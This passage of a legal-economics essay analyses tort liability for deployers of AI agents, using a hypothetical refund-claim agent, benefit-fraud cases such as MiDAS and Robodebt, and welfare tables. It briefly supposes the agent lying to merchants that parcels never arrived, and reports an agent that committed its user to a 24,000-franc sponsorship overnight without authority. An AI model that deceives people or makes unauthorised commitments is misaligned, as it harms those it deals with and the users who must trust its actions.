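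The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether Perplexity could avoid liability for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, "including tort claims" (quoted in McCarthy 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It also didn't have to consider the volume of the Assistant's actions. Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm was that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product. The judges found this evidence weak, and Amazon's cybersecurity concerns didn't convince them either.

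Still, the same reasoning would greatly affect cumulative harm if courts extended it to tort. Perplexity's position is close to a developer's, while the user who sends the Assistant shopping is the deployer. If 100,000 people each send an agent to a site once a day, the site gets as many visits as eBay got from Bidder's Edge, but no deployer makes more than one a day. The distinction between customers who use a tool to check a site and one company that does so repeatedly for profit appears in 1997 emails that came up in eBay's case, but the load on the server is the same either way. A court that looked only at each user's conduct would find nothing to object to, and the company that could limit all the visits at once would not be responsible for any of them.

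The refund firm is in a weaker position than Perplexity, because it runs the agent itself and sends the claims in bulk. But it could give customers software that files claims from their own computers. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what providers do to help their users. He worries that this will lead to inconsistent results and high legal costs.

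### One error repeated in every act

If a million acts each carry an independent one-in-100,000 chance of harm, they will almost always cause about ten harms. If instead there is a one-in-100,000 chance that a software flaw makes all million acts harmful, the expected number of harms is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or a million. Such a disaster can leave the deployer insolvent before it has paid its victims. A software error nearly bankrupted the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012.

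The two best-documented examples come from government benefits. Both involved older, rule-based software rather than AI agents, but they show how long one mistake can continue when people can only challenge its results one at a time.

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a system called MiDAS to look for benefit fraud. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the system sometimes spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March could appear to have hidden wages for that month. The system sent a short questionnaire, often to an online account that the person no longer used, and treated a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud. Penalties could reach four times the benefits in question, and the agency took the money from people's wages and tax refunds.

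The agency stopped making fully automatic findings of fraud in 2015. When it reviewed 22,427 of them, about 93% were wrong. A later review covered cases in which an employee had played some part, and about 44% of those were also wrong, so involving a person does not guarantee that they will catch the mistake.

An official could have exposed this in perhaps a few days by checking ten automatic findings drawn at random from the whole programme, and could have expected about nine to be wrong. But an appeal by one claimant could show only that the agency had made a mistake about that claimant.

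Courts did eventually consider the system itself, but under the state constitution rather than as negligence. The plaintiffs in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* argued that the agency had taken their property without proper notice or a chance to respond. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held 4–3 that they could seek damages from the state. The state had already refunded about $21 million, and it agreed to pay another $20 million in a settlement shared by more than 3,000 people. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, more than eight years after the lawsuit began.

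Australia made a very similar mistake on a much larger scale. From 2015, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt, the government compared the income people on benefits had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. Where the two didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, the system divided the annual figure by 26. If someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then had no income while on benefits in the second half, the system would calculate an income of A$1,000 every two weeks all year. It would record the person as having hidden half their income while on benefits, and the government would demand money back.

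Individual cases did reveal the flaw. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that reviewed such decisions, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government didn't appeal, so each ruling applied only to its own case, and the system kept issuing debts calculated the same way. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato.

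The total came out in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The error rate is hard to state as a single number because every debt based on averaging alone lacked a legal basis, but some of these people may have owed something.

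The plaintiffs in *Prygodicz* relied on unjust enrichment, which requires people to give back money they had no right to receive, and on negligence. It was doubtful whether the government owed benefit recipients a duty of care, and the settlement left the question open. The government refunded what it had collected and paid another A$112 million, including legal costs. After a royal commission published evidence in 2023 about what officials had known, the victims' lawyers went back to court alleging misfeasance in public office, a tort that requires officials to have known they were exceeding their powers or to have been reckless about it. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

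A private deployer would face different claims. Merchants can't sue the refund firm for misfeasance in public office, and generally can't sue it for violating their constitutional rights. A merchant that paid a refund by mistake might recover the firm's commission on it through a claim for unjust enrichment, but not the cost of staff time.

Negligence could work well against a repeated error, if the firm owes the merchants a duty. Suppose the refund agent confuses the day and the month in one courier's records, and reads a parcel delivered on 8 March as arriving on 3 August. If this leads to 500 wrong claims a day, merchants lose $25,000 a day, more than the $18,000 they lose to all of the firm's ordinary mistakes. A merchant who receives one of these claims can't tell it from the one claim in twenty-five that is usually wrong. But the cause is obvious when several hundred are examined together,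 and so is the precaution, since testing the agent on ten parcels with known delivery dates would have revealed the error. Causation is also much easier to prove than when the firm files too many claims, because fixing the date error would have prevented all of these losses.

Bringing the cases together is difficult because few merchants would sue over $50. They would need a class action, a public authority with access to the firm's log, or a marketplace that sees claims against many sellers.

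A repeated error also changes what the firm knows. Before anyone finds the flaw, the firm knows only that some of its claims will be wrong, much as a railroad knows it will have accidents. After a merchant reports the problem and the firm confirms it, the firm can identify the bad claims by courier and date. If it keeps filing them, it can no longer say its knowledge is merely statistical, and the merchants have a good case for fraud.

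## Strict liability for the deployer

A negligence rule can probably stop a refund agent that confuses days and months, but it can't stop a careful firm from filing 2,000 claims a day that cost merchants more than they are worth to the firm. Under strict liability, the firm would owe a merchant $50 for every wrong claim, however the mistake happened. The merchant would still have to prove that the claim was wrong, that the firm sent it and that handling it took $50 of staff time. But no court would have to examine the firm's checks or decide how many claims were reasonable.

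American law has no strict liability rule for refund firms. A court could make deployers strictly liable by extending the doctrine of abnormally dangerous activities, or a legislature could do so by statute.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts hold people strictly liable for harm done by abnormally dangerous activities, and blasting is the standard example. Shavell's 2018 article sets out the two main requirements in the third Restatement of Torts. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and must not be in common usage.

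The refund firm's claims fall outside the doctrine because they injure nobody and damage no property. Even if courts no longer required the harm to be physical, they would probably not find a highly significant risk, because the merchants lose $50 at a time. Under negligence, those losses total about $6.6 million a year, which is as much as a bad explosion might cost.

Shavell thinks it makes sense to require that an activity be dangerous, because strict liability can reduce harm much only if a lot of harm remains when people take due care. But by that reasoning, a court should compare the remaining harm with the value of each act, rather than look for large accidents. If each of a refund firm's claims did $4 of harm, a negligence rule would waste 64% of the attainable welfare. That firm would be a very good candidate for strict liability, even though its business is not dangerous in the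 usual sense.

The other requirement, that the activity be uncommon, is also hard to meet because courts treat many activities as common. Under the Restatement, an activity is common if a large fraction of the community takes part in it, as with driving. It can also be common if only one company does it but its operations are widespread, as with a gas company's pipes. Shavell lists cases in which courts have treated running a dam, irrigating crops, storing petroleum and displaying fireworks as common, although courts have disagreed about some of these. For AI agents, much would depend on how a court described the activity. Using an agent may soon be as common as using a van, but using an agent to file thousands of refund claims a day may stay rare.

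### Doing less or moving elsewhere

The best-known economic account of the doctrine comes from *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990). In January 1979, a railway tank car carrying 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical, leaked in a rail yard just south of Chicago. The authorities evacuated nearby homes for a few hours and ordered a clean-up that cost the yard's operator nearly $1 million. The operator sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. A trial judge held the company strictly liable, but a federal appeals court reversed the ruling.

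Judge Richard Posner, a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that negligence is good enough when people can prevent accidents by taking care at reasonable cost. Strict liability is for risks that remain however careful people are, where the best response is to move the activity, change it or do less of it. He illustrated this with an 1822 case in which a balloonist came down in a Manhattan vegetable garden and had to pay for the damage, including what a crowd trampled. Because nobody could steer a balloon at the time, he could have avoided the damage by flying somewhere else but not by taking more care in the air.

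The leak was different because it seemed to result from careless maintenance or inspection of the tank car. If people looked after such cars properly, spills would be very rare. Posner also doubted that strict liability would lead to a better route for the chemical. Railway lines meet in big cities, and a long detour around them on worse track could easily cause more accidents.

The refund firm fits this reasoning better than American Cyanamid does, except in the size of the risk. The firm already runs every check worth running on each claim, and one claim in twenty-five is still wrong. It can reduce the harm further only by filing fewer claims or different ones.

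Filing different claims corresponds to moving the balloon. Suppose half of the possible claims involve a courier with good records and do $1 of harm each, while the other half involve a courier with bad records and do $3 each. The average harm is still $2, and both kinds are equally valuable to the firm. Under negligence, the firm files 4,500 of each kind. Under strict liability, it files 4,000 involving the good courier and 3,000 involving the bad one. The total is the same 7,000 as before, but daily welfare is $25,000, compared with $24,500 under a limit of 3,500 on each kind. The firm makes this adjustment without any court having to know which courier keeps bad records.

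### Whether the activity should have to be uncommon

If agents are becoming common, the second requirement could exclude them from the doctrine just as they start to do more harm. Shavell argues that the requirement is a mistake. Suppose strict liability would usefully restrain the only person in town who blasts. It would restrain that person just as much if a hundred others also blasted, because the costs and expected damages the blaster compares would be the same. Exempting common activities therefore gives up this benefit for every person who engages in them. Shavell adds that it would be better to exempt only uncommon activities. If keeping a poisonous snake endangers the neighbours as much as driving endangers cyclists, society would gain much more from strict liability for the many drivers than for the few snake owners.

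Shavell traces the requirement to the first Restatement in 1938 and finds that its advisers invented it, when courts and scholars paid little attention to preventing accidents. He finds no equivalent in any other country he looked at. In England, the House of Lords said in a case about a leather works that a company storing large amounts of chemicals wouldn't escape strict liability merely because every tannery did the same. In a leading French case, the court held a department store liable without proof of fault after its delivery truck hit a girl.

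Posner has defended the requirement. He thinks strict liability would hardly reduce common activities, because people value them highly, but might stop an uncommon activity that few people value. Shavell replies that someone who pays for blasting may value it as much as someone else values an ordinary digger. More importantly, people usually decide how much of something to do, not whether to do it at all. The refund business, for example, is worth $40,500 a day to the firm under negligence, but the last claim is worth nothing after the cost of the check, so the firm would still drop 2,000 claims if it had to pay for the harm.

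Shavell's proof assumes that the harm from one actor doesn't depend on how many others do the same thing, which isn't true of crawlers that jointly slow down a website. This gap in his argument doesn't support the exemption, though, because it means a common activity can do more harm per act than a rare one.

Strict liability also encourages precautions that courts never examine, and this may matter more than its effect on the number of acts. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm that keeps an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. Similarly, the refund firm might test each new version of its model before switching to it. Suppose testing costs 20 cents a claim and prevents 50 cents of harm, but a merchant's lawyer would never find out whether the firm had done it. The firm skips the tests under negligence but runs them under strict liability, where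 it files 7,300 claims and welfare is about $26,600 a day. That is about $4,100 a day more than under negligence, twice the advantage strict liability had when it changed only the number of claims.

### Whom the proposals would bind

Legislators and scholars have proposed several strict liability rules for AI. Most would apply to developers, and few would hold a firm liable for harm if it had used someone else's model carefully.

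| Proposal | Who would be strictly liable | Position of a careful deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute's model bill, 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models, for catastrophic harm | Exempt |
| Representative Trahan's draft, October 2026 | Developers | Not the target |
| AI LEAD Act, 2025 | Developers, under products liability | Liable only in special cases |
| Porcaro's proposal, 2026 | Hosting providers and model users together | Liable |
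| European Parliament's proposal, 2020 | Operators of high-risk AI systems | Liable if the system is high-risk |

The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a bill for legislatures to adopt. The bill applies if general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations kill at least 100 people, seriously injure 500, do $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupt critical infrastructure. The harm can accumulate over any twelve months, so in principle many small accidents could count. But it would take about 150 refund firms to cost merchants $1 billion in a year, and wasted staff time isn't property damage.

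The draft by Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, would make it easier for third parties to sue developers for harm done by agents, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Stanciuc notes that reasonable care would be no defense, so the draft would cover residual harm, which a negligence rule would not.

The AI LEAD Act would apply products liability law to AI systems. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary. Even then, they could ask a court to dismiss them from the case if the developer was available and solvent (National Law Review, *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, 2025).

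Two other American bills go further in covering deployers, but apparently not through strict liability. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* describes a draft that would create new liabilities for both developers and deployers and expose developers to strict liability claims. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both the operators and the developers of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking. For developers, at least, the test is whether they put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills, which is close to a negligence standard.

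Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, suggests extending strict liability to users. The model's user and the hosting provider would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the whole loss from either. Porcaro was writing after a model that OpenAI was testing had breached several outside services. He admits that the doctrine has traditionally covered physical harm, but thinks courts or state legislatures could expand it to cover financial loss and stolen data.

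The European Parliament came closest to a rule for deployers. Its 2020 resolution included among operators anyone who had some control over a risk connected with an AI system and benefited from its operation. Operators of high-risk systems would have paid regardless of fault, up to €2 million when people died or were injured and up to €1 million for property damage and some economic losses. Operators of other systems, such as a refund agent, could have avoided liability by proving that they weren't at fault.

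Holding only the developer liable could reduce the number of claims, but it could also remove deployers' reason to check them. Suppose the developer pays for all the merchants' losses, passes its expected damages on as a charge per claim, and can't tell careful refund firms from careless ones. No firm can then lower its own price by checking its claims, so none of them checks. Each claim does $5 of harm and carries a $5 charge. The refund firm files only 5,000 claims a day, and welfare is $12,500, well below the $22,500 under negligence.

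The result improves if a negligence rule also makes deployers check their claims. The developer then pays only the $2 of residual harm on each claim and charges the firm $2 per claim, so the firm files 7,000 claims. This combination works as well as strict liability for the deployer, but only if the charge rises with the number of claims, unlike a flat monthly fee. The AI LEAD Act would probably not lead to such a charge, because an agent that is right in 24 cases out of 25 may have no defect.

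### Unpriced benefits

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence for AI developers partly because it takes more account of benefits that the developer doesn't capture. A court that judges whether conduct was reasonable can count the conduct's value to everyone.

The refund formulas show how large the unpriced benefit has to be for this to matter. Let e be the unpriced benefit of each claim. The right number of claims now satisfies

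10 − ky = c + l − e.

Negligence leads to (l − e)/k claims too many, or too few if e is larger than l. Strict liability leads to e/k too few. The losses are

(l − e)²/2k under negligence and e²/2k under strict liability.

Negligence is better than strict liability whenever e is more than half of l. If e is $1.50 and l is $2, the right number is 8,500 claims a day. Negligence leads to 9,000 claims and wastes $125 a day, while strict liability leads to 7,000 and wastes $1,125.

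Shavell proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy. In his example, a blasting job does $5,000 of harm and brings $1,000 of benefits to third parties, so the blaster should pay $4,000. Strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy produces that payment, whereas negligence sets the right price only if the harm and the benefit are equal. For the refund firm, a subsidy of $1.50 a claim would leave a net charge of 50 cents and lead to 8,500 claims.

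In theory this subsidy solves the whole problem, but courts can't grant subsidies, and legislatures seem unlikely to pay companies for sending refund claims. Reducing the damages instead would require a negligence rule as well, to keep the firm careful. If the firm owed $12.50 for each wrong claim instead of $50, the expected charge on a checked claim would also be 50 cents, but the firm would stop checking because the $1 check would save it only 75 cents in damages.

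So when no subsidy is available, the choice of rule depends on an estimate of e, which will vary widely between agents. Requiring people to pay for the maintainers' time when they send curl accurate vulnerability reports, for example, could easily do more harm than good. An unwanted advertisement has little value to anyone but the advertiser. Refund claims probably fall somewhere in between, and nobody seems to have measured their effect on merchants or couriers.

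### Deployers who can't pay

A liability rule works only if the injurer expects to pay. In comparing strict liability with negligence, Ramakrishnan treats incentives for care when the injurer might be insolvent as a separate issue, and the standard economic analysis explains why. A developer with $1 billion in assets might have a model with a 2% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster. A $15 million precaution that cut the chance to 1% would clearly be worth taking, because it would prevent $1 billion of expected harm.

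Under strict liability, the developer can lose at most $1 billion, so the precaution lowers its expected payment from $20 million to $10 million. The precaution costs $15 million, so the developer won't take it. Under negligence, taking the precaution removes the liability and saves the full $20 million, so the developer takes it. For disasters that would bankrupt whoever caused them, negligence can therefore lead to more care than strict liability.

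For ordinary refund errors, by contrast, a strictly liable firm would owe $14,000 a day. That amount hardly varies, and the firm can pay it out of its revenue as it arises.

The problem comes back if the firm can avoid paying. Merchants might not bother to claim $50, or might take two years to sue. By then the firm could owe more than $10 million and have paid its profits out to its owners. The table assumes that the firm expects to pay only part of the damages it owes, and that a negligent firm owes damages for all of its wrong claims. Welfare per day is in brackets.

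| Share of damages the firm expects to pay | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7,000 checked claims ($24,500) | 9,000 checked claims ($22,500) |
| Half | 8,000 checked claims ($24,000) | 9,000 checked claims ($22,500) |
| A quarter | 8,750 unchecked claims ($5,500) | 9,000 checked claims ($22,500) |
| A tenth | 9,500 unchecked claims ($2,400) | 9,500 unchecked claims ($2,400) |

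Under strict liability, the firm checks its claims only if it expects to pay at least a third of the damages, because a $1 check prevents $3 of harm. Under negligence, a fifth is enough, because the check frees the firm from liability for the whole $5. If the firm expects to pay between a fifth and a third, negligence is far better. Losses too small to sue over therefore weaken strict liability in much the same way as losses too large to pay, and the case for strict liability depends on damages being paid promptly and cheaply.

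A repeated software error is closer to the disaster case. If the agent confused days and months for a year before anyone noticed, the firm would owe merchants about $9 million more and might be unable to pay. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) asks when a business should pay for the harm it causes regardless of fault, considering the nature of the residual risk, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He would not extend such liability to AI financial advisers, because a market crash hurts all their clients at once and the advisers can't control it. His framework concerns physical harm, but the same questions are useful here. Ordinary refund errors are independent, and the firm can reduce them by filing less. A date error affects many merchants at once, as a crash does, but the firm could have prevented it with a simple test.

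### How merchants would respond

No liability rule gives both sides the right incentives. Because merchants lose only money, full compensation would leave them little reason to protect themselves. Suppose merchants can buy software, for a combined $4,000 a day, that cuts the cost of handling a wrong claim from $50 to $20. Under negligence, they bear the cost of wrong claims themselves. The software lowers that cost from $18,000 a day to $7,200, so they buy it, and welfare rises to $29,300. Under strict liability, the refund firm compensates them for whatever they spend on wrong claims, so they have no reason to buy the software, and welfare stays at $24,500. Negligence is now better by $4,800 a day, whereas without the software it was worse by less than half that amount.

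Courts can partly fix this, because they normally refuse to compensate a loss that the victim could reasonably have avoided. If a court awarded $20 for each wrong claim, merchants would buy the software, the firm would file 8,200 claims and welfare would be about $29,600. Strict liability would then be slightly better again. But the court would have to know what a sensible merchant would spend on a wrong claim, so it would have to make some judgment about reasonable conduct by the merchant, even though strict liability spares it from doing so for the firm.

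Shavell argues that injurers can usually take more precautions than victims, and more complicated ones, so giving injurers the right incentives matters more. That is true of blasting, where a bystander can do little except stay away. It is less obvious when the victims are merchants, who choose their couriers, keep the delivery records and decide how to process claims.

### One rule for software and another for people

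Henderson raises a different objection, that no current theory of tort law could justify a separate system of strict liability just for AI harms. For example, two merchants might each lose $50 on a wrong refund claim, one sent by an AI agent and the other by a clerk who made the same checks. Under a strict rule for AI alone, only the first merchant would recover the $50.

Such a rule could also be wasteful. Suppose clerks cost $2.50 a claim, make as many mistakes as the agent and are never negligent. The agent costs the firm $3 a claim, including $2 of damages, so the firm switches to clerks and files 7,500 claims. But a clerk's claim costs $4.50 including the merchants' losses. Welfare falls to about $13,100 a day, far below what it would be if negligence applied to everyone.

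However, liability for lapses already burdens people more than machines. If it adds $1.50 to the cost of each claim a clerk files, as in the earlier example, the total is $4 and the firm keeps the agent. Strict liability for the agent then removes most of an advantage software had over people.

A legislature could also avoid the distinction by applying strict liability to anyone who sends refund claims in bulk, whether they use an AI agent or human clerks. This would answer Henderson's objection about a separate system for AI, and the point that an AI-enabled treadmill and a demolition robot pose different risks. The main drawback is that owners could split their firms to keep each one below the number of claims that counts as bulk.

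Some arguments for strict liability have nothing to do with efficiency. In 1905, the crew of a steamship kept it tied to a dock in Duluth, Minnesota, during a violent storm, replacing the ropes as they wore out. In *Vincent v Lake Erie Transportation* (1910), the state's supreme court agreed that this was prudent but made the ship's owner pay for the damage to the dock, because the crew had saved the ship at the dock owner's expense. A merchant could argue that the refund firm likewise earns its money at the merchants' expense and should pay them even if its conduct is reasonable. The comparison is imperfect because the crew knew which dock they were damaging, while the firm doesn't know which of its claims are wrong.

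Shavell discusses a more general principle from the legal scholar George Fletcher. Under this principle, people should pay for the harm they cause when they impose a risk on others who don't impose a similar one on them, but only for negligence when the risks are mutual. This favours the merchants for now, because they don't impose a comparable risk on the refund firm. It would favour them less if they began using their own agents to dispute refunds and those agents made as many mistakes at the firm's expense.

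Shavell replies to Fletcher with the example of farmers who burn their fields and sometimes set fire to their neighbours'. The risks are mutual, so damages would move back and forth. But if each farmer could prevent $500 of losses a year with a $100 precaution that courts can't observe, strict liability would leave every farmer $400 better off. Firms and merchants whose agents sent each other large numbers of claims could gain similarly, if settling the damages cost less than the harm that liability prevented.

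## Treating the agent like an employee

Employers are already subject to a rule somewhere between negligence and strict liability. If a delivery driver runs a red light and hits a cyclist, the employer has to pay, even if it hired, trained and supervised the driver as well as anyone could. But if the driver was careful and the cyclist swerved into the van, the employer owes nothing.

This is vicarious liability, under which one party, usually an employer, pays for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf. It combines the other two rules, because the employer is liable however careful it was, as under strict liability, but only if the employee was careless, as under negligence. The employee must also have been acting within the scope of the job, and the rule generally doesn't apply to people who hire independent contractors.

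If the refund firm used clerks, it would pay for their lapses in this way. An AI agent is not a legal person and can't commit a tort, so a court or legislature would have to extend the rule to cover it. Several scholars, including Lior, have argued for something like this, as Ramakrishnan notes while criticising the idea.

### The mail carrier's commute

The link between vicarious liability and the number of acts comes from an Indiana case. Robert Farringer, a rural mail carrier, was driving to work when he failed to give way at an intersection and killed another driver, Glenn Konradi. Konradi's estate sued the United States as Farringer's employer. The trial judge dismissed the claim because commuting normally doesn't count as part of an employee's work.

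The appeals court sent *Konradi v. United States* back to the trial court. Posner (1990) reasoned that an employer may already be taking all the care in hiring and supervision that anyone could reasonably demand, and yet could still prevent accidents by changing how much its employees do. For example, a company that sends salespeople out by car from one central office could reduce their driving by opening branches closer to its customers. A court that looked only for carelessness by the company would never consider the branches, but the company will consider them if it has to pay whenever a salesperson drives carelessly.

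The Postal Service had made a similar choice. It required rural carriers to use their own vehicles on their rounds, so they had to drive to work rather than take a bus or carpool. If the Service paid for accidents on the commute, it would have a reason to compare their cost with that of buying its own vans.

Posner called this reasoning "highly speculative", because buses and car pools are rare in rural America, and he declined to lay down a general rule. The other two judges agreed only that the case should go back to the trial court. Judge Ripple thought there was a real dispute about whether Farringer was acting for the Postal Service, and Judge Manion thought the government should probably win unless it had fired Farringer for breaking a specific rule about commuting. *Konradi* therefore illustrates how an economist explains vicarious liability, but it is weak evidence that courts apply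 it for that reason.

Another of Posner's arguments fits AI agents better than it fits mail carriers. He argues that without vicarious liability, employers would have a reason to prefer employees with too little money to be worth suing, because employees who might have to pay damages would want higher wages to cover the risk. An AI agent has no money and is paid no wage, so victims bear the losses from its mistakes unless the deployer is liable.

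### What the rule does to the number of claims

The refund agent still gets one checked claim in twenty-five wrong, at an expected cost to merchants of $2 a claim. Some of these mistakes, such as reading "left with a neighbour" as "not delivered", are ones a court would call careless in a person. Others come from errors in the courier's record that nobody would have suspected. Suppose the careless mistakes account for 80 cents of the $2. If courts treated the agent like an employee, the firm would pay those 80 cents and the merchants would bear the other $1.20.

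The firm would then file claims until the next one was worth $1.80 to it, which happens at 8,200 a day.

| Rule | Expected payment per claim | Claims a day | Merchants' uncompensated loss a day | Welfare a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $0 | 9,000 | $18,000 | $22,500 |
| Vicarious liability | $0.80 | 8,200 | $9,840 | $23,780 |
| Strict liability | $2 | 7,000 | $0 | $24,500 |

Vicarious liability removes 40% of the excess claims but 64% of the waste, because the claims it removes first are the ones worth least to the firm. More generally, write u for the harm per claim that courts don't class as fault. With k as before, the firm files u/k claims too many, and the loss is

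u²/2k.

The rule controls the number of claims only to the extent that courts call the agent's mistakes careless. If courts classed only 10% of the harm as fault, u would be $1.80 and welfare would be about $22,900, hardly better than under negligence. If they classed 90% as fault, welfare would be within $20 a day of the best attainable.

It follows that a better agent doesn't necessarily reduce the excess. Suppose a new model stops making the mistakes that a careful person would avoid, and keeps the rest. The harm falls to $1.20 a claim, and none of it counts as fault, so the firm goes back to filing 9,000 claims. The right number is now 7,800. The firm files 1,200 too many, just as it did before. (Welfare is much higher, at $29,700, but that is because the agent is more accurate.)

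Vicarious liability also gives the firm no reason to avoid claims that go wrong through nobody's fault. In the earlier example, one courier's claims did $1 of harm each and the other's did $3. If the extra $2 comes entirely from bad records that any careful person would have trusted, the firm pays the same 80 cents on either kind of claim and files 4,100 of each. Under strict liability, it would file 4,000 of the $1 claims and 3,000 of the $3 claims. This is a weakness in Posner's argument as applied to agents, because vicarious liability leaves victims to bear the harm that people can reduce only by doing less.

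The effect on hidden precautions is similar. Testing new model versions costs the firm 20 cents a claim and prevents 50 cents of harm, so the firm would just break even on the tests if 40% of that harm counted as fault.

Sorting the mistakes also costs money. At 8,200 claims a day, 328 are wrong, and someone has to decide which of them were careless. The gain over negligence is $1,280 a day, so it disappears if each decision costs the two sides more than about $4 in total. Strict liability requires no such decisions. Posner worried about litigation costs even in a case about a death, and a $50 loss justifies far less spending on litigation.

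Finally, under vicarious liability, merchants can recover only if a careless clerk would have been liable to them, so the numbers above still depend on a duty to avoid causing purely financial loss.

Lies are an exception, because fraud doesn't require a duty of care. Suppose the agent discovers that merchants pay faster when told that a parcel never arrived, and starts writing this about parcels that were merely late. A clerk who did this would commit fraud. Even if the firm knew nothing about it, and so committed no fraud itself, it would have to pay under vicarious liability. Ramakrishnan, who is otherwise critical of the rule, counts this as a significant advantage, since a developer whose model defrauds a stranger may owe nothing in negligence today. Ramakrishnan would prefer to fill this gap by extending the duty of care to cases where a model behaves much like a serious human wrongdoer.

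### When the agent departs from its task

An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. Courts hold the employer liable for an accident during a detour, such as a driver stopping for coffee between deliveries, but not during a frolic, such as a driver taking the van to the beach for the day.

*Acting with AI* applies this distinction to agents. If an agent replaces its assigned goal with one that nobody gave it, the paper treats this as a frolic. The user's liability then ends, and the developer becomes strictly liable for having built a system that could abandon its assigned goal without checking back. To decide whether this has happened, a court would check the log for a chain of steps connecting the harmful act to the user's goal.

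An unauthorised act can still be aimed at the user's goal. In March 2026 the *New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight the agent agreed on his behalf to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). *Acting with AI* does not class this as a frolic, because the agent was still trying to get him into the event. The paper instead compares Heyneman to a client who hires an independent contractor. Such a client specifies the result but not the means, and is generally not liable for how the contractor does the work. Responsibility would fall mainly on whoever let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation, although a user who knowingly gave it blanket authority could share the blame.

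The contractor comparison seems reasonable for one person who sends an agent on one errand, but it would work badly for the refund firm. A firm that told its agent only to recover whatever customers were owed would look like a client, while one that set limits on doubtful claims would look like an employer and pay more because it exercised more control. Posner warned against a similar result in *Konradi*, where Farringer's postmaster had allegedly told carriers to wear seatbelts and drive straight to work. He wrote that an employer shouldn't become liable because it took steps to make its operations safer.

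He suggested defining the scope of employment differently, by asking whether liability would lead the employer to change its activities for the better. An accident in an employee's own home falls outside the scope because the employer could hardly have prevented it. On this test, almost everything the refund agent does falls inside, because it acts only when the firm runs it, with accounts and permissions that the firm provides. Even if the agent drifts away from its task, the firm could have run it less or given it fewer permissions. The developer may be better placed to stop the drift itself, but the firm decides how many hours a day the agent runs.

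Ramakrishnan takes a narrower view of scope. If a user sends an agent to buy party supplies and it defrauds someone in an unrelated exchange, Ramakrishnan thinks holding anyone vicariously liable would strain the doctrine. That is probably right under current law, since an employee who did the same would be acting for themselves. But an employee who steals on the side keeps the money and has their own reasons to stop or carry on. With an agent, only the people who built it or put it to work can respond to liability.

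Vicarious liability would still need ordinary negligence alongside it. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is edible. If the model made up the answer, one might call it careless. If it found the answer in a database its developer had supplied, the model may have behaved reasonably, although the developer was careless. Similarly, if the refund firm bought cheap delivery data and its agent had no reason to distrust it, the agent has done nothing wrong, and the merchants must sue over the firm's own choice of data.

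Most of this critique applies to developers, who lose control of a model once other people can download it. A deployer still controls its agent, as an employer controls an employee, so vicarious liability suits deployers better than developers.

### Careless compared with whom?

The 80 cents depends on what courts count as a careless claim. For a clerk, the standard is what a reasonable person would have done. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should likewise judge them by objective standards and hold the people who use them responsible. They add that, in general, nobody should get a reduced duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI agent.

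This principle is attractive, and it would prevent the refund firm from escaping liability for lapses by replacing its clerks with an agent. But Ayres and Balkin don't apply the human standard everywhere. When a language model invents crimes that someone supposedly committed, they compare it to a defectively designed product and ask whether its designers took reasonable care. They reject the comparison to a careless journalist because journalists are expected to check sources and language models don't work that way. If courts also treated the refund agent as a product, they would examine its testing and checks, find them adequate, and not hold the firm liable for the individual mistakes.

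A lot therefore depends on whether a court judges the particular claim or the agent's overall record. If it judges the claim by asking whether a careful person would have sent it, it has to decide how much time that person had. A clerk with an hour for each claim would catch many more mistakes than one with five minutes, but an hour would be absurd for a $10 refund. The comparison also excuses some mistakes that software could easily avoid. An agent could compare thousands of a courier's records in a few seconds and notice that the dates were always a day late. No clerk would do this, so an agent that failed to do it would not be careless by human standards.

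The alternative is to compare error rates and treat mistakes above a benchmark as fault. A diagnostic model might be compared with doctors, or a self-driving car with human drivers. Suppose the refund agent and human clerks both get 4% of claims wrong, agents in the trade average 3%, and the best agent on the market gets 1% wrong but costs $2 more per claim. Suppose also that the firm pays only for mistakes above the benchmark, and that switching to the average agent or the best one wouldn't be worth the cost.

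| What a court compares | Share of harm classed as fault | Claims a day | Welfare a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim, with what a careful person would have sent | 40% | 8,200 | $23,780 |
| The error rate, with that of clerks | 0% | 9,000 | $22,500 |
| The error rate, with that of the average agent | 25% | 8,500 | $23,375 |
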